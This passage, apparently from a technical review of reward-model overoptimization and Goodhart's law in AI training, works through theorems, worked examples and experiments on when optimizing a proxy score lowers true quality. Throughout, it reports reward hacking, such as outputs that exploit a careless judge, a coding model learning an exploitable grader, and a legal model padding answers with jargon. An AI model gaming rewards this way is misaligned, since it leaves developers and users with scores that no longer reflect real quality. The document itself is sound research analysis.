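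This is limited evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models. The optimizer covered only a tiny part of the space of possible sequences. The researchers could observe only the total score, and a light-tailed total suggests light-tailed error without guaranteeing it. Both models are also small and old.

If we accept the result, light-tailed independent error should allow steady improvement, yet experiments with reward models have repeatedly measured a fall. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the most likely explanation is that the error is not independent of true value, though they do not rule out that the reward models in the 2022 experiments had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

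Dependence can spoil the guarantee even when the error averages zero at every level of true value. In one of their examples, V follows a standard bell curve. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the noisy middle band, so true value cannot climb past 1 in the limit, however hard one selects. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It is actually 1, the top of the band, but their point stands, because the gain is no longer unlimited.)

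### A rare exploit

An example shows how dependence produces each kind of curve. Suppose 999 outputs in 1,000 are ordinary, and their value and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The remaining output is an exploit, such as a page of empty headers that satisfies a careless judge. It outscores every ordinary output, but its true value is −1.

Best-of-n returns an ordinary output only if none of the n draws is an exploit, which has probability 0.999ⁿ. Write m(n) for the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, and v for the exploit's true value. Half of the ordinary outputs' proxy gain is real, which works out to m(n)/√2, so

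average true value = 0.999ⁿ · m(n)/√2 + (1 − 0.999ⁿ) · v

| n | Chance of returning an exploit | No exploits exist | v = −1 | v = 0 | v = +1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.77 | 1.51 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 1.79 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 2.60 | −0.98 | 0.02 | 1.51 |

With v = −1, true value peaks just before n = 100 and ends well below its starting level of about 0. With v = 0, it loses all of its gain and returns to its starting level. With v = +1.5, it climbs to about 1.9 near n = 400 and settles at 1.5. In this last case, a developer who compared only the first and last outputs would see a clear success and miss the better result near n = 400.

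All three curves eventually flatten at the average true value of whatever the proxy ranks highest, as best-of-n curves do in general. For small n, the result depends on how well the proxy ranks typical outputs. For very large n, it depends only on the top of the ranking, where a proxy can be wrong even if it is right almost everywhere else.

Ordinary tests of the proxy would hardly detect the problem. If the exploit has a proxy score of 10 and v = −1, the correlation between proxy and true value across the starting model's outputs drops only from 0.71 to 0.68. Only one random pair of outputs in 500 contains an exploit, so accuracy on held-out comparisons would be almost the same with or without it. The example also doesn't require heavy-tailed errors. The largest errors are rare and bounded, but they do harm because they fall on the outputs with the highest proxy scores.

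El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case of dependence between the error and the goal. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. Only the thickness of its tail differs, and the tail is thicker where the goal is worse. As selection gets stronger, the highest scores come from worse and worse outputs, and the average goal falls without limit. Measuring the error's average and variance separately for good and bad outputs would not reveal the problem.

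Errors with a thinner tail can sometimes do more harm than errors with a thicker one. In an example from the 2025 paper, the goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and large errors are much more likely when the goal is near zero. Among outputs with an error above x, the average goal is x^−(b−1), where a larger b means a thinner tail. At x = 10 this is 0.1 for b = 2 and 0.01 for b = 3. The average falls faster with the thinner tail because an error of a given size is then stronger evidence that the goal is close to zero.

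These examples are constructed, so they leave open why real errors would be largest on bad outputs. One source is limited effort, if effort spent on pleasing the judge leaves less for the content. Another is feedback from the people an algorithm serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose users gradually come to like whatever it shows them, and a proxy that underestimates this change. Across the 100,000 candidate algorithms they drew, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The candidate with the highest proxy score achieved 986 on the goal, while the best candidate achieved 56,539. As they acknowledge, the simulation only suggests what could go wrong and is not evidence about real recommenders, since it is a single simulation with chosen parameters.

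### How many times the curve can turn

In the exploit example, true value changes direction at most once. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a general theorem to this effect for selecting among a model's outputs. As selection pressure increases, average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The theorem assumes that true reward is bounded, that no two outputs have the same proxy score, and that more pressure steadily shifts probability toward outputs with higher proxy scores. Best-of-n meets the last condition, and so does the exponential weighting that an ideal KL penalty produces.

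For best-of-n, one can see the reason from the rate at which average true reward changes with n, treating n as continuous:

∫ r′(u) · uⁿ · ln(1/u) du

This is a weighted sum of the slopes of r. The weights are always positive, and they move toward the top ranks as n grows. Early on, the slope over the whole range matters, and later only the slope near the top does. That leads to four regimes:

- If true reward rises with proxy rank at both the bottom and the top, more selection always helps.
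- If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, average true reward climbs to a peak and then declines. Khalaf and colleagues call this regime reward hacking.
- If it falls at the bottom and rises at the top, selection does harm at first and helps later, which they call reward grokking.
- If it falls at both ends, any selection does harm.

The theorem's name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", is easy to misread. One of its four regimes is steady improvement, which is possible even with an imperfect proxy. In the Gaussian case, half of the proxy gain is error, yet average true value rises with rank all the way to the top. Only the shape is supposed to be inevitable, meaning that if true reward rises and later falls, it will have a single peak. Whether it falls at all depends on how the proxy ranks the best-scoring outputs, and the theorem assumes nothing about that.

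Even the claim about the shape is too broad as stated, because the proof treats a function that changes with n as if it were fixed. Suppose true reward is 1 in the bottom half of the ranks, 0 from there to the 90th percentile, 1 up to the 99.9th, and 0 above that. The average under best-of-n is then 0.5ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ. It starts at 0.60, falls to 0.39 at n = 3, climbs to 0.95 near n = 45 and then falls toward zero, so it turns twice. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if r turns at most once, which is often a reasonable assumption. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical work with log-normal errors, the goal also rose again after falling, following an initial rise, though they warn that the computation may be unreliable. A first drop in the gold score is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that the best point has passed.

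Khalaf and colleagues use the single peak to choose n. Their method takes a sample of outputs with both proxy and gold scores and solves for the n at which the gold score's rate of change is zero. They tested it on 44-million-parameter reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels flipped in some runs. The method found a good stopping point when the gold score rose and then fell. When the proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, the best choice was not to select at all. The method requires gold scores and a sample large enough to contain the rare outputs that cause the fall. An exploit that occurs once in 1,000 outputs will probably be missing from a sample of 200.

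### Is harm the default under strong optimization?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that there is always some gap between what developers intend and how a model behaves, because developers can neither write down exactly what they want nor train a model that perfectly satisfies what they did write down. The theorems on optimizing a proxy guarantee a good outcome only when this gap meets narrow conditions, and nobody can show that a real gap meets them. Nobody can tell in advance where further optimization starts to do harm either, so they want a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose systems.

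They are right that independence and light tails are strong assumptions. Without them, safety is not guaranteed, but harm does not necessarily follow. Harm occurs only if the outputs that the proxy ranks highest are actually bad. Several measured curves level off or keep improving. The argument gives a good reason not to rely on a good outcome when the stakes are high, but it does not show how likely a bad one is.

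*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more formal argument for pessimism. In its model, an agent's reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. The designer fixes the proxy in advance. The agent then learns everything about its environment and picks the plan with the highest expected proxy reward. The baseline is the value of the status quo, which an agent acting at random would roughly preserve because it is too incompetent to do much damage. Optimizing an arbitrary reward function would typically give a much worse result than this baseline. The paper defines a catastrophe as a result below some threshold T between these two levels.

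Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the designer's true preferences that a proxy must contain to avoid a catastrophe:

bits ≥ (1/p) · [ T log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q)) ]

Here q is a small number that reflects how well one does by optimizing an arbitrary reward, and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. The bracket grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p appears because many safe outcomes will turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to rank a long list of alternatives correctly. With T = 0.5 and q = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits, which requires at least 4 million comparisons between pairs of outcomes because each comparison supplies at most one bit. That is a large number of comparisons, but a feasible one.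 Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger, because they define an outcome as the entire future record of what an agent observes, and specifying one might take terabytes.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. It treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent draws, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next, but reward models are useful because they generalize across similar cases. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. The multiplier 1/p then depends on how easily the agent can reach some outcome in a group, and it stays large only if no broad group of safe outcomes is easy to reach. The theorems also assume that what the designer values is unrelated to what is attainable, that the agent is a perfect maximizer, and that nobody corrects the proxy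 after deployment, though Marklund and colleagues suggest that continued feedback could reduce the burden.

They also prove that moderate optimization can help. For any positive amount of information, there is some proxy and some level of pressure at which the agent does better than the status quo, provided that some of the equally good default plans turn out better than others. Together, the results show that performance can rise under light pressure but ends in catastrophe under unlimited pressure.

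That catastrophe is a fall below the starting level, which is possible because the proof that independent error cannot do net harm applies to selection from the starting model's own outputs. Best-of-n selects this way, so even a worthless proxy returns outputs of average quality for that model. The agent in this theory selects from everything it could possibly bring about, most of which is much worse than the status quo. For a language model, the equivalent would be a search over all possible strings of text, nearly all of which are gibberish. Independent error can therefore do net harm once the search moves beyond what the starting model would normally produce. Reinforcement learning can move that far, because each update changes the model that generates the next batch of outputs.

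## Drift beyond the examples the reward model learned from

A reward model usually learns from answers that the starting model wrote, so its scores are most reliable for answers of that kind. Optimization makes high-scoring answers more common, including some that the starting model almost never wrote. The reward model has to extrapolate to score these. If longer or more confident answers were usually better in its training data, it will probably give even higher scores to answers far longer or more confident than any in that data. Some extrapolated scores will be too high and others too low, but the errors don't cancel out, because optimizing for high scores favors overrated answers over underrated ones.

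Gao and colleagues suspect that this drift caused most of the fall in their 2022 experiments. On this view, the coefficient β, which bends their curves down, was smaller for larger reward models because those models were more robust on unfamiliar answers. They did not test this interpretation separately.

### A line fitted to short answers

Suppose an answer's true quality depends only on its length and equals 10x − x², where x is the length in hundreds of words. Quality is then highest at 500 words. The lengths of the starting model's answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50. The reward model is 6x + 3.75, the straight line that best fits the quality of these answers. It accounts for 98.6% of the variation in their quality, so a test on held-out answers from the same model would show very little error.

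Ideal training with a KL penalty shifts this bell curve toward longer answers without changing its width, and a weaker penalty shifts it further. If the average length rises by t hundred words, the proxy score rises by 6t, true quality changes by 6t − t², and the KL divergence is 2t².

| Average length | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 words | 2 | 6 | 5 |
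| 500 words | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| 800 words | 72 | 36 | 0 |
| 1,000 words | 128 | 48 | −16 |

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true gain is d(4.24 − 0.5d). This has the same form as the best-of-n law from the 2022 experiments, d(α − βd). The coefficient α comes from the slope and β from the curvature, and the line matches only the slope.

Optimizing this proxy with best-of-n would do little harm. The highest-scoring of 60,000 answers would average only about 410 words, because the starting model writes a 500-word answer about once in a billion tries. Reinforcement learning can make answers much longer than that.

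The fall also depends on how good the unfamiliar answers really are. If true quality leveled off after 500 words, the same proxy and training would produce a plateau.

*CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports such a drift in a video generator. The reward model scored the generator's unfinished internal representation of a video, which takes less computation than scoring the finished video. Over 1,000 steps of training against this fixed reward model, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a benchmark score for motion fell from 68 to 28 and one for image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2. The generated videos also became more alike in the reward model's internal features, clustering in a region with high scores. The reward model scored generated videos 0.12 higher than real ones at the start of training and 0.24 higher at the end.

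### What KL divergence leaves out

KL divergence measures only how much a model's output probabilities differ from the starting model's, so a harmless change can produce a larger value than a dangerous one. Suppose an answer has 100 places where the starting model chooses evenly between two synonyms. A model that always chooses the first is 100 × ln 2 ≈ 69 nats away, but its answers mean the same thing. Now suppose a user asks whether two drugs that are unsafe together can be combined, and the starting model answers correctly 90% of the time. A model that answers correctly only 10% of the time is 1.76 nats away.

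The same divergence can also reflect different changes in a model's output, depending on the method. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was. At n = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10 nats, a group of answers with a combined starting probability of 10⁻¹⁵ still has almost no chance of being selected. With the same divergence, reinforcement learning could make those answers 30% of the model's output. The divergence could also come from changes that, as Gao and colleagues point out, affect neither the proxy nor the gold score.

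A KL penalty therefore discourages useful changes along with harmful ones. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained a model on coding tasks with an exploitable grader. Without a penalty, the reward hacking rate reached 49.8%. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the hacking but kept accuracy within 3 points of the starting model's, so it also removed most of the benefit of training. A more selective penalty, on outputs that the starting model rarely produces in its default persona, suppressed the hacking and kept the accuracy gains.

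### Proxies that correlate with the truth, and the situations an agent reaches

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build the idea of drift into their definitions. They call a reward function a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under a base policy, which corresponds to the starting model. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward below the base policy's, so a fall from the peak is not enough on its own.

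One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate well under normal driving. A policy optimized for average speed has its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely. Human drivers rarely do this, so the correlation under normal driving gave no information about how blocking the ramps would affect commutes.

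Their main theorem gives a minimum for the true gain:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of p/p₀ − 1 under the optimized policy, where p/p₀ is how many times more likely each situation-action pair has become. The further the policy moves from the base policy, the larger the proxy gain must be to guarantee any true gain. In the length example, r is 0.993, and the theorem guarantees an improvement only up to an average of about 320 words, although true quality keeps rising until 500.

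Chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive to rare behaviour than KL divergence. An action that has become 1,000 times as likely counts as ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the chi-squared average.

The theorem also compares how often the two policies reach each situation, whereas the usual KL penalty compares only the actions they choose there. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step chose actions close to the base policy's, but the small differences added up, and the patient's blood glucose ended far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalized changes in how often the policy reached each situation, which they estimated with a network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where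 higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

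Without a penalty, optimization made every policy worse than its base policy. The KL penalty on actions prevented most of that harm but brought no real improvement in the glucose and pandemic simulations. For a chat model that gives a single answer, the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent, and the advantage of chi-squared over KL was smaller than the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations. The results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties work, because the researchers reported each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer usually cannot measure.

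### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

If unfamiliarity causes the fall, a penalty on unfamiliar answers should remove it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested this with best-of-n. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model selected one. The true score was whether that answer was correct.

The researchers measured familiarity by training a second network to predict the reward model's internal activations on the language model's ordinary answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The prediction error is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. Their method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward. They also tried selecting answers by the penalty alone. The table gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

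| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty reduced the drop from almost 8 points to 1.5. When the researchers measured familiarity using a random network's activations instead of the reward model's, accuracy at n = 512 reached at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same series of tests.

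This supports the idea that the harmful selections were unusual answers, but it is not a clean test of extrapolation. Selecting by the penalty alone uses the reward model's internal activations but not its score. This worked well, and on the two harder tests it beat combining the score and penalty, so the penalty must do more than correct errors in the score. Formatting may be part of the explanation, because typical answers follow the required format more often, and favoring them helps regardless of the reward model's errors. In one case, the reward model's first choice out of 1,000 answers was wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place.

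The theory in the same paper illustrates the difference between drift and harm. It assumes that answers follow a bell curve and that the reward model is right about the features its training data cover and arbitrarily wrong about the rest, which have no effect on true quality. Yu and colleagues prove that caution does better than plain best-of-n in this setting. But true quality does not fall even under plain best-of-n, because independent, bell-curve error only slows its rise. For true quality to fall, the unfamiliar features must themselves be harmful, as extra length is after 500 words.

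### Limiting how far selection can go

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a simpler remedy and analyses it mathematically, without experiments. The procedure generates N answers and returns a random one from the top 1/M by proxy score, rather than the top answer. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, it picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring answers.

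Their measure of performance is the win rate, meaning how often the chosen answer is truly better than a random answer from the starting model. Let ε be the rate at which the proxy and the true reward disagree about pairs of the starting model's answers. Up to constant factors, the proxy's errors reduce the win rate by at most

best-of-N: N · ε · ln(1/ε)

random choice from the top 1/M: M · ε + 1/N

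Both bounds have a further term for good answers that the procedure fails to find. The first bound grows with N because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely, so rare answers that the reward model scores wrongly can become common. Choosing from the top 1/M can make an answer only about M times as likely, no matter how many answers one draws.

In the earlier example, one output in 1,000 was an exploit with a true value of −1 that outscored everything else, and best-of-5,000 returned it 99% of the time. With M = 10 and a large N, the new procedure returns the exploit only 1% of the time, and the average true value is about 1.2. With M = 100, it returns the exploit 10% of the time, but its other answers are better, so the average is about 1.6. With M = 1,000, the top 1/M consists entirely of exploits, and the average is −1. The procedure makes a large N safe, but M can still be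 too large. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that M needs tuning and expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice where developers do not need this protection.

### Ensembles

An ensemble uses several reward models and takes their average score, or their lowest score to be cautious. This reduces errors that differ between the models. If each model's error is a shared part S plus an independent part E, the average of k models has an error variance of Var(S) + Var(E)/k, so adding models reduces only the second term.

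Taking the lowest score has the same weakness, because it helps only where the models disagree. In the length example, suppose several reward models each learn from a separate set of 10,000 short answers. At 800 words, their scores would typically differ by about a tenth of a point, but all would be about 36 points too high.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, according to Yu and colleagues, who add that training several large reward models is often too expensive.

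### Retraining on fresh outputs

If the reward model fails because it has not seen the new kinds of answer, labeling some of them and retraining it should help. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. In each round, the current language model answered 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model. They then optimized a 410-million-parameter language model against it for 6,000 steps.

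In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large divergences, provided that each round of optimization began again from the starting model. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds together gave the best results, but it also gave the reward model more data, which would help even if the data were not fresh. Training on only the latest labels, which kept the amount of data the same, also prevented the collapse. This is good evidence that the gold score fell partly because the reward model was unfamiliar with the new answers.

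The gains diminished after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged again once the language model's answers were very different from the newly labeled ones, as expected if drift is the cause. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds did no better than using the latest one, although ensembles did much better when the reward models were larger.

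A better reward model did not reliably repair a language model that had already deteriorated. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's language model instead of restarting, the model's average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to its outputs becoming less varied during long optimization.

Fresh examples also need informative labels. Su and colleagues kept refitting their video reward model on the generator's latest samples without collecting new human judgments. Instead, they trained it to score preferred real videos above both generated videos and lower-quality real ones. With no other safeguard, the generator's average benchmark score fell from 82.0 at step 350 to 71.9 at step 450, well below the untrained generator's 81.4. A lower learning rate only delayed the collapse. The collapse probably happened because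 a reward model can tell real videos from generated ones by details that have little to do with quality.

The average reached 84.1 when the researchers also used real videos to constrain the generator. They stopped rewarding it once its score matched that of a comparable real video, kept its internal features close to those of real videos, and continued to train it on real data. Refreshing the reward model therefore worked only when combined with these constraints.

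Baldo and colleagues added new criticisms during training instead of relying on new preference labels. At intervals, a language model read the counselling model's recent replies and wrote penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. A judge then applied these penalties to every later reply. This allowed training to continue for longer before scores on external benchmarks fell, and the final results were better. The method still helped after the researchers had retrained the reward model on the bad habits already found, which suggests that retraining had left some flaws that further optimization could exploit.

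## Diversion of limited effort to what the score counts

A fall caused by drift depends on the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers, but true performance can also fall without such errors. Suppose a score measures two qualities perfectly in every answer but leaves out a third that people value. If all three draw on something limited, such as the space in an answer, raising the first two can reduce the third.

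*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically. In the model, the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. A resource constraint limits how much of them the world can have at once, and each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes. An optimizer keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows.

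### A recommender with four goals

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Because of the squaring, each increase in an attribute uses more of the 100 units than the last. Raising one from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, because diversity and especially well-being are hard to measure.

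Let the two scored attributes both equal x and the two unscored ones both equal y. When the system uses the whole resource, x² + y² = 50, and true utility is 2x + 2y. A small increase in x then forces y down by x/y times as much, so true utility changes at a rate of

2(1 − x/y)

for each unit of x. Suppose the system starts with little revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being, at (1, 1, 7, 7).

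| Scored attributes, x | Unscored attributes, y | Proxy | True utility | Slope of true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | +1.7 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 | +1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 | −1.2 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | −12 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | steeper than any limit |

True utility peaks when all four attributes equal 5 and then falls faster and faster. The last 0.07 increase in x raises the proxy by 0.14 but lowers true utility by almost 1.9. The system ends up worse than it started, but the loss is finite because the unscored attributes cannot go below zero.

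The outcome also depends on the starting point. At (1, 1, 1, 1) the system uses only 4 of the 100 units, so the optimizer can raise x to 7 without taking anything from the unscored attributes. True utility rises from 4 to 16, then falls to 14.1, still far above where it started.

### When the loss has no limit

A limited resource alone does not make true utility fall. Suppose two attributes are limited by x + y ≤ 10, and true utility is x + y. Moving a unit from y to x leaves the total at 10, so true utility levels off. For it to fall, the scored attribute must use more of the resource per unit as it grows, or people must care less about each further unit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine these two effects as *sensitivity*, the utility gained from a little more of an attribute divided by the resource it uses. In the recommender, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s). This starts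 at 0.5 for the scored attributes and 0.07 for the unscored ones, so shifting resources to the scored ones helps at first. It does harm once their sensitivity drops below that of the unscored ones.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the optimizer settles in a final state, every unscored attribute is at its floor there. If an unscored attribute were above its floor, lowering it slightly would free some of the resource for a scored attribute and raise the proxy. However small that gain, the optimizer would not have finished. They point out that the final state may still be acceptable, depending on how bad the floors are.

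The second theorem covers unlimited losses. Its condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is *compact*, which here means that no attribute can go to plus or minus infinity within the set. If the condition holds, optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes true utility down to any given u or lower, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails for some u, there is a proxy that the optimizer can raise as far as possible while true utility keeps returning to that u or higher.

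The constraint x + y ≤ 10 fails this condition, because the state (1000, −990) is feasible and still has a true utility of 10, but the constraint eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2 meets it. Under the second constraint, x cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. Lowering y from −5 to −10 raises x only from 0.690 to 0.693, while true utility drops from −4.3 to −9.3. An optimizer that counts only x will make this trade and then keep lowering y for even smaller gains in x. If y has a floor of −5, true utility falls no lower than −4.3.

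The quality of an answer usually has a lower limit (accuracy, for example, cannot fall below zero), so the first theorem is the better guide to what might happen to a language model's answers.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. The first is to have the optimizer hold every unscored attribute constant. Each gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in true utility, but this is hard to arrange when the list of attributes is long and partly unknown. The second is for people to keep changing the proxy so that it counts the attributes with the highest sensitivity. In the recommender, they would stop once all four attributes reached 5. Updating the proxy works if the optimizer changes the world slowly relative to the updates and does not waste resources. If the optimizer might destroy a large amount of well-being for a negligible gain in revenue, the only safe choice in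 the model is to switch it off at once.

### The economics of unmeasured work

The idea comes from the economics of employment. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. In one of their examples, critics of paying teachers by their students' test scores feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and skill in speaking and writing, which the tests did not cover. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may make more pieces but of lower quality, or wear out the machines.

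In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a home builder, the homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful and courteous. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and does not mind how that work is divided. The job is worthless to the homeowner if carefulness gets no attention. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the builder to put all the effort into punctuality, so the best contract has no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some evidence for this way of thinking from studies finding that electronics firms tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure.

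The result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. If work on one task makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured task also increases work on the unmeasured one. The same may be true of a language model, since careful reasoning could improve both the accuracy that a score measures and the clarity that it ignores.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economic model to AI. They assume an agent has a fixed budget of effort and responds partly to the evaluation and partly to the true goal. They prove that qualities outside the evaluation get no more effort than they would under the best possible allocation. This does not imply that performance falls during training, because the starting model may be even further from that allocation. They acknowledge that the shortfall in effort shrinks when the same effort improves several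 qualities, and they leave experiments to future work.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because tools interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so the work of checking every interaction grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. They doubt that a single overall score could cover all the interactions, because a single number gives feedback on only one dimension. This reason is unconvincing. The harm depends on what a score leaves out, not on how many numbers it contains, so a single number equal to true utility would not divert any effort.

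### What happens where training meets a limit

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain the fall geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies have a fixed total, so time spent on one thing is not available for another. The possible combinations of frequencies form a many-dimensional shape with flat sides. The proxy and the true reward are both weighted sums of the frequencies, so each has a fixed direction in which it rises fastest.

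If the angle between those two directions is less than 90 degrees, an optimizer that starts inside the shape and follows the proxy will raise both the proxy and the true reward at first. When it reaches a side of the shape, it has to move along that side in whatever direction still raises the proxy. That direction can lower the true reward.

A two-dimensional example shows why this does not always happen. Suppose the proxy is y and the true reward is x + y, so the angle between them is 45 degrees. The optimizer starts at (0, 0) and moves straight up, raising both rewards equally, until it meets a limit at (0, 4). The slope of that limit determines what happens next.

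| Limit | Loss of x for each further point of proxy | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + y ≤ 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| x + y ≤ 4 | 1 | 0 |
| x + 2y ≤ 8 | 2 | −1 |

With the same proxy and the same true objective, the true reward can keep rising more slowly, level off or fall. To predict which will happen, a developer who knew exactly how far apart the two objectives were would still need to know what the agent had to give up at the limit.

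Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the fall occurs in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent must cross. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with a randomly drawn one. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases, and less often when the proxy was close to the true reward. The percentage depends on which worlds and rewards they sampled, so it is not an estimate for real systems. But the result shows that a fall is common, though far from universal, even when the proxy is a fixed formula with no learned errors.

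They also derived a rule for when to stop. Under the optimization they analyse, the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance shrinks along the path. If the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ, training should stop when this rate drops below sin θ times its initial value. In the flat example, sin 45° is 0.71, and the rates along the three limits are 0.89, 0.71 and 0.45, so the rule stops training only at the third. In the simulations, the rule prevented every fall in true reward. However, it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall.

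### What is scarce in a language model

The theorems are about idealized optimizers, and fatigue does not limit a language model. Applying them to a language model is only an analogy until we identify what is limited. There are at least four candidates: the length of an answer, the probability that the model spreads over possible answers, the training signal in each update, and the parameters that store what the model has learned.

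Response length is the most concrete example of a limited resource. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, using a score that counted citations, legal jargon and words but did not depend on whether the answer was right. They told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No" and cut off every response at 256 tokens. Responses averaged 136 tokens early in training and 250 in the second half. On 320 test questions, the share of responses with a proper final answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Accuracy, which counted a missing answer as an error, fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

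Unanswered questions account for the entire fall in accuracy. The trained model was right on 65.7% of the questions it answered, compared with 55.6% before training, but it answered only about 35 questions. On a smaller test set it answered five and got one right. These samples are too small to show whether its legal reasoning changed. Accuracy on the smaller set had already fallen below the starting model's, to 33%, by step 45 of 476, with no recorded rise before that.

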